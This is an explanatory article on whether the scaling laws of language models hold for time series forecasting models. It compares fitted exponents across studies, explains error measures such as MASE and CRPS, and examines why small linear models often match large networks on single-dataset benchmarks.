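# Do the scaling laws of language models hold for time series forecasting, and what limits the data?

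## What is a scaling law, and what would it mean for one to hold in forecasting?

A time series is a sequence of numbers recorded in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a shop's weekly sales. Forecasting means estimating the values that come next. Energy suppliers, retailers and data centre operators use these estimates to plan. For most of the field's history, forecasters fitted a separate model to each series or collection of related series. In the past few years, developers have also built time series foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many different series and then used to forecast new ones without further training.

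Developers of forecasting models followed the example of large language models, which improved in a regular way as they were given more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), training text and computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to such results, that gives a model's error as a function of these resources. If forecasting models follow scaling laws, a developer can estimate in advance how much a network ten times larger would improve forecasts. If they don't, or if the gain is tiny, the money may be better spent elsewhere.

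### The language-model results

A language model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most language models and most time series foundation models. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found three separate power laws:

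L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss on text held back from training, N is the number of parameters (excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the amount of computation, used optimally. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants whose values depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Each formula holds only while the other two resources are plentiful. Each is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line for parameters stayed straight across six orders of magnitude.

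None of the three formulas has a floor, so an infinitely large model would reach a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this to be impossible, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no bend in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

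L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible error, the loss of an ideal predictor of the same text. A / N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

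Those values turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding the original data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The published fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their model Chinchilla. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters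 hardly changes as computation grows.

The two teams also disagreed on how to spend a larger budget. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It beat Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same computation on far less text. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the network shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, which made training on less data look worse than it is. A fitted exponent therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the kind of data.

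### How to read an exponent

If error follows a power law with exponent b, increasing the resource tenfold multiplies the reducible part of the error by 10^(−b). If b is 0.076, that factor is 0.84, so the reducible error falls by 16%. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, going from one billion parameters to ten billion lowers the loss from about 2.38 to 1.99. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

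| Fit | Resource | Exponent | Ten times the resource lowers | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | parameters | 0.076 | the whole loss | 16% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | data | 0.095 | the whole loss | 20% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | computation | 0.050 | the whole loss | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | parameters | 0.34 | the parameter term | 54% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | data | 0.28 | the data term | 48% |
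| Besiroglu and colleagues | parameters | 0.348 | the parameter term | 55% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | data | 0.366 | the data term | 57% |

The exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues are several times larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues, but they apply only to the part of the loss above the floor E, which is much smaller than the whole. With the corrected values, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of that, and the parameter and data terms for about 0.08 each. Ten times the parameters would cut the parameter term by 55% but the total loss by just over 2%. Anyone who compares exponents across studies should therefore first check whether each formula includes a floor.

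A good fit also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for models far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes their own runs well. When the researchers fitted it to smaller runs and predicted larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened.

### The forecasting task

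A forecasting model estimates the future values of a series from its most recent ones. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which developers compare most foundation models, defines the task as finding the probability distribution of the next h values, given the last l values and any covariates. Here l is the input length, h is the forecast horizon, and covariates are other variables that help with the forecast, such as the weather or a planned promotion. With hourly data, an input length of 720 and a horizon of 24 mean forecasting the next day from the last thirty days.

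A point forecast gives one number for each future step. That is often not enough, because people who plan staffing or trade electricity need to know how bad a plausible bad outcome would be. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, usually as quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value the outcome should fall below nine times out of ten.

Most foundation models are transformers, which work on sequences of vectors, so developers first have to turn the numbers into vectors. They usually start by cutting the series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model family. The model rescales each series by its own running average and spread, because series differ in units and scale. It then cuts the result into patches of 32 values and converts each patch into a vector. Attention layers combine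 each vector with information from the vectors of earlier patches. A last layer turns the newest patch's vector into five quantiles for each of the next 32 values. The longest input the model accepts is 8,192 values, which is only 256 patches.

A patch takes the place of a token, but the two are only loosely alike. Kaplan and colleagues' language models assigned a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in their vocabulary. A time series value can be any number, so a forecasting model has to describe a distribution over a continuous range.

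### Foundation models and single-dataset models

A single-dataset model learns from the dataset it will forecast. For example, a network trained on past readings from 300 electricity meters forecasts future readings from the same meters. Meyer and colleagues note that such models generalise poorly beyond their dataset and need retraining for a new one. A foundation model is already trained when it is applied to a new dataset. Its forecast for a dataset absent from its training is called zero-shot.

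Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, hypothesize that single-dataset models and foundation models differ in how they learn a series' dynamics. Suppose each value in a series is the previous value times a fixed number φ, plus noise. Forecasting the next value requires the latest value, which is given, and φ, which can be estimated only from many observations. A single-dataset model can learn φ during training and store it in its weights. A foundation model's weights stay fixed, so it has to estimate φ from the input each time. If this is right, input length is a separate resource alongside parameters, training data and computation, and a study that tests foundation models on short inputs may understate what they can do.

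"More data" also means different things for the two kinds of model. A single-dataset model gets a longer record of the same meters, while a foundation model gets more series, mostly from other sources.

### Measuring forecast error

An average error of 5 is small for a series with values in the thousands but large for one that never passes 10. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found many of the measures then in use inadequate for comparing accuracy across series, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). MASE divides the average size of the forecast's errors by the average size of a naive forecast's errors on the training part of the same series. GIFT-Eval uses the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

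Suppose a shop has recorded two years of quarterly sales and forecasts the third.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, actual | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Year 2, actual | 12 | 23 | 31 | 22 |
| Year 3, seasonal naive forecast | 12 | 23 | 31 | 22 |
| Year 3, model's forecast | 14 | 24 | 32 | 23 |
| Year 3, actual | 15 | 25 | 34 | 24 |

Within the training years, using year 1 as the forecast for year 2 would have missed by 2, 3, 1 and 2. The average of these errors, 2, is the scale that MASE divides by. In year 3 the model misses by 1, 1, 2 and 1, or 1.25 on average, so its MASE is 1.25 / 2 = 0.625. The seasonal naive forecast misses by 2.5 on average, so its MASE is 1.25. GIFT-Eval divides the model's MASE by the seasonal naive MASE, which gives 0.5, meaning the model's average error is half that of the seasonal naive forecast. The benchmark's overall figure is the geometric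 mean of such ratios over 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon.

For probabilistic forecasts the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is low when the forecast puts most of its probability close to y. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error. GIFT-Eval approximates the integral with nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a lopsided penalty. For the 0.9 quantile, an outcome above the forecast costs 0.9 per unit of distance and an outcome below it 0.1. The benchmark divides the total by the size of the actual values, and again by the seasonal naive result.

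In training, many developers minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave high probability to what happened. This is the closest measure to the language-model loss, but for continuous values the model gives a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the loss can fall below zero. A power law requires positive values, so Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, an early study of scaling in forecasting, added 2 to the loss. They warned that such a constant can change the exponent. If a loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 when the resource grows tenfold, for example, the exponent is 0.097, but adding 2 to both values reduces it to 0.030. Exponents for negative log-likelihood therefore cannot be compared directly with those for MASE or CRPS, or with those for language models.

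### Three claims that "scaling works" can mean

A scaling law may mean that loss falls as a power law within one controlled experiment, where researchers train many models of one design on one corpus and vary only the parameters, the data or the computation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of language models, notes that scaling laws usually come from such experiments and that the fitted numbers may change with the architecture. Edwards and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on forecasting models with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters. They measured the error on the next value only. They expected better next-step predictions to improve long forecasts and showed a few examples of this, but they did not fit a law for longer horizons.

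Someone choosing between two released models needs to know whether the larger one forecasts unseen data better. Released models differ in design, training data and other respects besides size. In the GIFT-Eval results that Meyer and colleagues collected, size predicts the ranking within the Toto 2.0 family but not across families. The Toto 2.0 models improve with each increase in size, with CRPS falling from 0.4963 with 22 million parameters to 0.4814 with 313 million, 0.4784 with one billion and 0.4759 with 2.45 billion. But two much smaller models score better than the largest Toto 2.0 model. The Meyer team's own t0-beta scores 0.4738 with 256 million parameters, and TimesFM-3.0 leads the table at 0.4557 with 331 million.

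Another claim is that the gain from scaling is worth its cost. The Toto 2.0 model with 2.45 billion parameters has a CRPS only 1.1% lower than the model with 313 million, though it is nearly eight times as large. That gain might be worth the cost to the operator of a national grid, who has one demand series and expensive mistakes, but it might not be to a retailer who forecasts a million products every night. A good fit to a power law doesn't show that scaling is worthwhile, because even a perfect fit with an exponent of 0.01 means an improvement of only about 2% for every tenfold increase in scale.

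### Why the language results guarantee none of this

Edwards and colleagues began by cautioning that the results from language and images did not guarantee scaling laws for time series, because the data differ in kind. They noted that a token can carry far more meaning than a single number. A billion time points is therefore not equivalent to a billion tokens of training data, and a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter needs to be tested on time series before anyone relies on it there.

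The exponents may depend on language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the power law in test error to two statistical properties of natural text. If that explanation is right, there is no reason to expect the same exponent for traffic counts or share prices. The paper also cites work that found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, data with no explicit power-law structure. So the general shape may well recur in forecasting, but only experiments on time series can show how steep the curve is and where it flattens.

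Noise most directly affects whether scaling is worthwhile. Many events that move a series, such as a competitor's sale or a broken sensor, leave no trace in its earlier values, so no model can predict them from those values, however large it is. The irreducible error may therefore be a large share of the total, and it differs from one series to the next. Even in language, the figures for Chinchilla show that when the reducible part of the loss is small, a steep exponent lowers the total loss by only a few per cent.

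Performance on unseen data depends on how much different sources have in common, and language sources have a lot in common. Kaplan and colleagues trained only on web pages, and the loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on web pages, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same best split between parameters and data for computer code as for ordinary text. GIFT-Eval, by comparison, covers seven domains, including energy, sales, healthcare and finance, at intervals from seconds to years. Aksu and colleagues measured strong trends in the economic and financial series and very weak ones in transport, which was also the hardest domain to predict by their measure of entropy. Forecasters still disagree about whether training on one domain helps with another, which is an empirical question. Dai and colleagues report that critics doubt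 one model can serve all domains, and that some models trained on a single dataset perform about as well as foundation models on particular tasks.

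## Do models trained on large mixed collections of series follow power laws?

Three research teams have fitted power laws to forecasting models trained on mixtures of many datasets. In all three studies, error fell as the teams added data or computation, and a power law described the fall well. The gain from a tenfold increase in either differs greatly between the studies, partly because they used different error measures and different forms of the power law. Nearly all the models were small, with 100 million parameters or fewer.

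### The first fitted exponents

Edwards and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions, on about 8 billion time points from 38 sources. Simulated energy demand of American buildings made up 31% of the points, and recordings of speech and birdsong made up another 24%. Most of the rest came from climate records and traffic sensors. Share prices and trading volumes contributed 0.5%. Each model took 256 past values of one series and returned a probability distribution for the next. The team held back 5% of the series for testing.

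They varied one resource at a time. To test parameters, they trained networks of about a thousand to 100 million parameters on the whole corpus. To test data, they trained a network of 20 million parameters on smaller and smaller fractions of the corpus, keeping each source's share constant. For computation, they recorded the lowest error that any network had reached after a given number of arithmetic operations. To each set of results they fitted

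L(A) = (A_0 / A)^b

where A is the amount of the resource, A_0 is a fitted constant and b is the exponent. Like the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, this one has no floor.

| Resource | Exponent for squared error | Ten times the resource lowers it by | Exponent for CRPS | Ten times the resource lowers it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parameters | 0.042 | 9% | 0.036 | 8% |
| data | 0.062 | 13% | 0.027 | 6% |
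| computation | 0.031 | 7% | 0.028 | 6% |

The parameter results span nearly five orders of magnitude, but the curves for squared error and CRPS bend slightly for the smallest networks. The same happens at the lowest amounts of compute. For these curves, the exponent applies only beyond the bend.

### What the exponents amount to

Squaring exaggerates differences, so a 9% fall in the average squared error is a fall of only about 5% in its square root, which is in the same units as the data.

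Halving the squared error would take 2^(1/0.042), or roughly 15 million, times as many parameters. That figure shows how shallow the curve is, but it is not a reliable prediction. Rounding alone makes it uncertain, since an exponent of 0.0415 gives 18 million and one of 0.0425 gives 12 million. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a forecast reaches beyond the tested range, and that estimating an error floor adds further uncertainty.

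A floor on the error would change both the exponent and how far larger networks could reduce the error. Edwards and colleagues rescaled each training series to a standard deviation of 1, so a forecast that always gave the series' average would have a squared error of about 1. On this scale, their formula gives an error of 0.077 for a network of 10 million parameters and 0.070 for one of 100 million. If 0.05 of this were noise that no model could predict, the part above the floor would fall from 0.027 to 0.020, which is an exponent of 0.13, three times the published one. But no network, however large, could reduce the total error to half of 0.070. At a million parameters, the formula with this floor differs from the published one by only 2%, which is easy to miss in noisy training runs.

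The same problem has appeared in language models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests power laws on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. On a text-prediction benchmark, adding a floor cut the average error of such predictions from 22% to 6% for one version of Pythia.

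Small exponents also make it hard to tell a power law from other curves. Over a hundredfold increase in parameters, an exponent of 0.042 lowers the error by 18%. A curve with the same endpoints that fell by an equal amount with each tenfold increase would differ from the power law by about 0.5% at the midpoint. The power law's fit therefore needs to be compared with that of other curves. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) makes such a comparison for small transformers of different sizes trained on random walks. A power law fitted to their loss had less than a sixth of the average squared error of an exponential curve. The forecasting results are stronger evidence that error falls slowly and steadily than that it follows one exact formula.

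### Why these exponents cannot be set beside the language ones

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, nearly twice the 0.042 of Edwards and colleagues. It would be wrong to conclude that forecasting models improve half as fast, because the language exponent describes a logarithmic loss. If a model's errors followed a normal distribution with a constant spread, the two measures would be related by

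negative log-likelihood = ½ ln(squared error) + constant

Under these conditions, if squared error follows a power law with exponent 0.042, negative log-likelihood falls by ½ × 0.042 × ln 10, or about 0.05, for every tenfold increase in scale. A power law would require it to fall by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, so the same models cannot follow an exact power law in both measures.

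Edwards and colleagues also fitted power laws to the negative log-likelihood after adding 2 to it, which amounts to assuming that the loss cannot fall below −2. Under that assumption, the exponents are 0.151 for parameters, 0.188 for data and 0.101 for computation, which are larger than those for language models.

The exponent depends heavily on the constant added to the loss. Their formula implies a loss of about −1.60 at 10 million parameters and −1.72 at 100 million. Adding 2 makes these 0.40 and 0.28, which gives the published exponent of 0.151. Adding 3 makes them 1.40 and 1.28, and the exponent drops to about 0.04. The models and their improvement of 0.12 are the same in both cases. Edwards and colleagues also caution that some of the larger networks may not have finished improving on this measure.

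### Forecasting new datasets

All the test series in that experiment came from the same sources as the training series. Some were sea temperatures from the same grid as the training data, and the test and training values there are closely related. People usually want a foundation model for data from other sources.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. They trained on 16.8 billion time points from 39 datasets, with transport, energy and climate supplying about 28% each. The in-distribution test used held-out data from this corpus. The out-of-distribution test used other public collections, including electricity, weather, tourism and hospital series, with forecasts of up to 192 steps. The main networks were encoder-only transformers, in which future values start as blank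 placeholders and every position exchanges information with every other.

As the networks grew from a thousand to 100 million parameters, the negative log-likelihood fell along nearly parallel lines on the in-distribution test and the test on new datasets. It was higher on the new datasets by a roughly constant amount, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found when they tested language models trained on web pages on books. The lines for computation were also similar on the two tests, but adding training data improved the in-distribution result more.

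The team also measured the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, which divides each error by the actual value. By this measure, all three resources helped more on the new datasets. Whether the models seem to gain more on familiar or unfamiliar data therefore depends on the error measure. MAPE deserves some caution because percentage errors become very large when the actual value is close to zero, and a few of them can dominate the average.

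Yao and colleagues plot their power laws and give two rules of thumb that imply approximate exponents. They expect doubling the training data to reduce MAPE to about 90% of its previous value on new datasets and 97% on familiar ones, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.15 and 0.04. Ten times the data would then reduce MAPE by about 30% on new datasets and 10% on familiar ones. They also advise increasing data in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a network twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data.

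This advice is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that enlarging the model helps more than collecting data. They obtained the 0.8 by dividing the parameter exponent by the data exponent, so the data exponent must be larger. Ten times the data should then lower the error more than ten times the parameters would. Their ranges may explain part of the conflict, since they varied parameters by a factor of 100,000 and data by a factor of under 2,000. They also recorded the lowest error in the parameter runs but the average error over training in the data runs. Because they varied each resource separately, they never tested the recommended combination directly.

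### When a regular improvement becomes useful

Models can follow a power law and still forecast worse than a classical method. Yao and colleagues compared their pretrained networks with exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values, weighted toward recent ones, and needs much less computation. The networks beat it at every size on familiar data, but on new datasets they needed at least 3 million parameters to do so. The power law held across more than three orders of magnitude of model size below that threshold.

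Results on individual datasets were also less smooth than the average. On daily births in the United States, networks with 10,000 and one million parameters failed to reproduce the repeating pattern, but one with 10 million parameters reproduced it well. Yao and colleagues compare such jumps to the emergent abilities of language models, which appear only above a certain size. They describe all three of their examples as unseen data, but one, Australian electricity demand, is also in their list of training datasets. The test collection also includes 862 hourly traffic series, and the training corpus contains 862 weekly series from the same archive under the same name. Some of the data labeled out-of-distribution may therefore be similar to the training data.

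### Whether the design changes the slope

Yao and colleagues trained decoder-only networks on the same corpus and found little difference from the encoder-only ones. On familiar data, the encoder-only networks did slightly better and improved slightly faster with size. On new datasets, the two designs scaled almost identically.

They then retrained the designs of Moirai and Chronos, two released foundation models, to rule out differences in training data as an explanation for the results. Moirai is an encoder-only model that can relate several variables to one another, cuts series into patches of several lengths, and combines several types of probability distribution in its forecasts. It beat the plain encoder on familiar data. On new datasets it improved less as the networks grew, and the plain encoder overtook it.

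Chronos sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins and predicts the next bin, much as a language model predicts a word. Its negative log-likelihood barely improved with size. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which scores a forecast one bin away from the truth no better than one a hundred bins away, so they switched to a symmetric version of the percentage error. Chronos was then slightly better than the plain decoder on familiar data. On new datasets, its error was higher at each size but fell at a similar rate as size increased. Only Moirai clearly improved less with size.

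*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) reports that earlier research on translation, images and speech found that the task largely sets the exponent, while the design of the network mostly shifts the whole line up or down. Chronos fits that pattern, but Moirai doesn't. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Yao and colleagues used the same maximum learning rate, 0.001, throughout. Edwards and colleagues had found that the best maximum falls as networks grow, and that a badly chosen one can make a large network worse than a small one, so they adjusted it for each size. With a fixed rate, a design that needed a different one at large sizes would look as if it scaled badly.

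Design also affects how much extra computation improves forecasts. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares encoder-only and decoder-only models that all received 2,048 past values and trained for 100,000 steps. Shorter patches produce more vectors per series and so take more computation to process. Decoder-only models gave the best results when computation was limited, and encoder-only models with patches of eight values gave the lowest errors overall. Going from patches of 16 values to patches of eight doubled the training computation and improved results only modestly. A developer can therefore use extra computation for shorter patches, more parameters or more data, and a single exponent for computation depends on which of these the experiment varied.

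### A best size for a fixed budget

One recent experiment seems to contradict the others. Chiang and Cambria (2026), in *TailDART*, trained models with 0.5 million to 10 million parameters under a fixed limit of 3 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. The loss fell to about −0.43 at 2.6 million parameters, then rose to −0.24 at 10 million. They chose 2.68 million parameters for their final model, built for financial forecasting. But the scaling experiment used 21 general public datasets, mostly on energy, transport and weather, so it doesn't show that small models work better on financial data.

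A U-shaped curve is also what the language-model laws predict when the budget is fixed. Training computation C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data processed. A larger model therefore has to train on less data. Replacing D with C / (6N) in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives

L = E + A / N^a + B × (6N / C)^b

As N grows, the parameter term shrinks and the data term increases. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, the formula gives the following losses above the floor for a budget equal to Chinchilla's.

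| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.181 | 0.032 | 0.213 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| 700 billion | 0.14 trillion | 0.036 | 0.174 | 0.210 |

The model with 700 billion parameters does worse than the one with 70 billion because it was trained on too little text. With a larger compute budget, it would do better than the smaller model. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods for finding the best model size, as summarised in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), fits a parabola to the losses of models of different sizes at each compute budget and takes the size at the lowest point. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), a study of models trained on chemical formulas, the best size rose from about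 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10^15 operations to about 700 million at 10^19. To show that large forecasting models are a poor use of compute, a researcher would have to find that the best size stays the same as the compute budget grows.

Chiang and Cambria don't claim such a limit, and they warn that the models with 5 million and 10 million parameters may have trained too little and that they used one learning rate for every size. The amount of data per parameter gives some reason to suspect the tuning. If each run used the whole budget, the model with 2.6 million parameters processed about 1.9 billion time steps, or 740 per parameter. The largest model processed 500 million, or 50 per parameter, which would be ample for a language model by Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20. Either forecasting models need far more data per parameter, or the larger models had the wrong settings, and this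 experiment can't show which.

Chiang and Cambria also fitted power laws with a floor. Their dense models, which use all their parameters for every input, have an exponent of 0.40 for computation and 0.60 for data. Ten times the computation would remove 60% of the loss above the floor, and ten times the data would remove 75%. Because of the floor, these exponents can't be compared with those of Edwards and colleagues. The fit for computation uses only six budgets and has three adjustable numbers, so its close match to the points is weak evidence for the formula.

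In the data experiment, the gains shrank beyond about 30 million time steps, but all the models had about 2.6 million parameters. A small network can stop improving with more data long before the data run out. The fitted floor of −0.44 therefore includes any error that a larger network could have removed.

The financial results give no reason to prefer the smallest models for accuracy. Chiang and Cambria tested their small model on 73 series of currencies, shares, interest rates and other assets. Its MASE on daily returns was 0.859, while Sundial, a released foundation model with 128 million parameters, reached 0.798, about 7% lower. Sundial was also more accurate on weekly and monthly returns. The small model took 0.7 milliseconds per daily forecast against Sundial's 7.0, which may make it the better choice for a trading system that needs an answer within a millisecond.

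### Where the fits are weakest

Edwards and colleagues, like Chiang and Cambria, measured the error on the next value only. In a series sampled every few minutes, the next value is usually close to the last one, so a simple rule already captures most of what can be predicted. At long horizons, larger models might gain more, because they can use daily and weekly patterns, or less, because more unforeseeable events intervene. Yao and colleagues found improvement with size at horizons of up to 192 steps, so the trend is probably not limited to the next value. However, they pooled different horizons and left the effect of the horizon on the exponent to later work.

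The data were also less noisy than much of the data forecasters work with. Edwards and colleagues removed very noisy datasets because they made training unstable. Yao and colleagues kept only series whose estimated signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise. Noisier series have a higher minimum error, so the same improvement in the model would lower their total error by a smaller percentage.

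Both teams forecast each series using only its own past. Edwards and colleagues note that some climate series are inherently hard to predict this way, since the weather in one place depends on conditions elsewhere. Experiments with several related variables might therefore produce a different exponent as well as a lower floor. Yao and colleagues say such experiments are lacking because large, varied collections of multivariate series are scarce.

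Developers have since trained much larger models but have not fitted power-law exponents to them. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, trained using a method designed to keep the best learning rate the same at every width. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) describes encoder-only transformers trained on 230 billion real observations plus synthetic and mixed series. These transformers had roughly 35 million to 250 million parameters, by the usual formula of 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Their MASE and CRPS on GIFT-Eval improved consistently as the networks became wider or deeper.

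Even these results would be hard to turn into an exponent, because the networks differ in shape as well as size. Wen and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks beat shallow, wide ones of similar size. Edwards and colleagues had found that shape hardly matters until the width exceeds about 100 times the number of layers, after which accuracy drops steeply. In the experiment on depth, Wen and colleagues kept the width at 1,024 and used 4, 8, 12 or 20 layers, so the two smallest networks have width-to-depth ratios of 256 and 128, both above that limit. If the limit also holds for these models, part of the improvement with depth comes from a better shape, and a power law fitted to the four networks would exaggerate the benefit of size.

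## Why do small models often win when training uses only one dataset?

Bigger networks forecast slightly better when trained on large mixtures of datasets. But for years researchers mostly trained and tested each forecasting model on one small public dataset at a time. In those tests, models with a few thousand parameters often matched transformers with millions. Both findings can be true if a small dataset holds too little information for a large network to benefit from its extra parameters.

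### Linear models on the standard benchmarks

In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng and colleagues asked whether transformers deserved their popularity for long forecasts. They argued that attention ignores the order of its inputs and that adding position labels only partly restores it. Their model, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, forecasts each with a weighted sum of its values, and adds the two forecasts. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), DLinear matched or beat transformers across the standard benchmarks.

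Splitting off a moving average adds nothing to what DLinear can express, because a moving average is a weighted sum of past values. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, point out that DLinear can produce exactly the same forecasts as one plain linear map from past values to future ones. With 720 past values and 720 future ones, the plain map has 519,120 parameters and DLinear has twice as many. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear variants are equivalent to ordinary linear regression. Solving the regression with a formula, instead of training step by step, gave better forecasts in 72% of their test settings.

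Later designs are far smaller. FITS, which keeps only the slower oscillations in the input, has 10,000 to 50,000 parameters and matches the transformer PatchTST. SparseTSF forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days, using the same weights for all 24 hours. To forecast 720 hourly values (30 days) from the previous 720, it needs a 30-by-30 table of weights plus 25 for a smoothing step, or 925 parameters in total.

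Nearly all these papers use the same eight datasets. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists the following sizes for the training parts of these datasets.

| Dataset | Variables | Interval | Training steps | Training values, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 and ETTh2, each | 7 | 1 hour | 8,545 | 60,000 |
| ETTm1 and ETTm2, each | 7 | 15 minutes | 34,465 | 240,000 |
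| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 5,120 | 41,000 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 36,792 | 770,000 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 18,317 | 5.9 million |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 12,185 | 10.5 million |

Even Traffic is about 1,600 times smaller than the corpus of Yao and colleagues. The plain linear map above has more than eight times as many parameters as ETTh1, a dataset of readings from an electricity transformer, has training values.

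### What ALinear tested

Li, Chen and Tang (2025), in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?*, concluded from such benchmarks that the scaling law of language models does not carry over to forecasting. Their model, ALinear, splits the input into trend and seasonal parts as DLinear does, but adapts the moving average and the balance between the parts to the forecast horizon. It also gradually reduces the seasonal part at more distant steps. They compared ALinear with ten other models on seven datasets (those in the table above except Electricity), at horizons from 48 to 960 steps. They fixed the input length at 96, forecast each variable from its own past, and averaged five runs with different random seeds. ALinear had the lowest error in 71.4% of cases, with under 1% of the parameters of the large models.

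Parameter count explains less of small models' success than the title suggests. At a horizon of 720, ALinear has 139,684 parameters, four more than DLinear with the same input length. For any given horizon, both models compute a weighted sum of past values, so they can express the same forecasts. Yet on ETTh1 at 960 steps, ALinear's squared error was 0.090 and DLinear's was 0.288. That gap must come from how the models were trained, because they have the same form and nearly the same size. TimesNet, which Li and colleagues single out for its size, also scored 0.090.

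Some larger models did much better than ALinear at short horizons. At 48 steps, TimesNet's error on Traffic was 0.148, less than half of ALinear's 0.308. On Weather, the transformer Pyraformer had an error of 0.290, compared with 0.407 for ALinear.

The input length also matters. With hourly data, 96 values cover four days, so the input doesn't include the same hour of the previous week, although Traffic and Electricity have a weekly cycle. *FreqLite* (2026) compares a small PatchTST, which is a transformer, with several linear-scale models at two input lengths. At 96, PatchTST had the lowest average error, 0.3541, against 0.3589 for the FreqLite model and 0.3989 for DLinear. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, ALinear won most of the cases at this length. At 336, FreqLite beat every other model in its comparison, including PatchTST.

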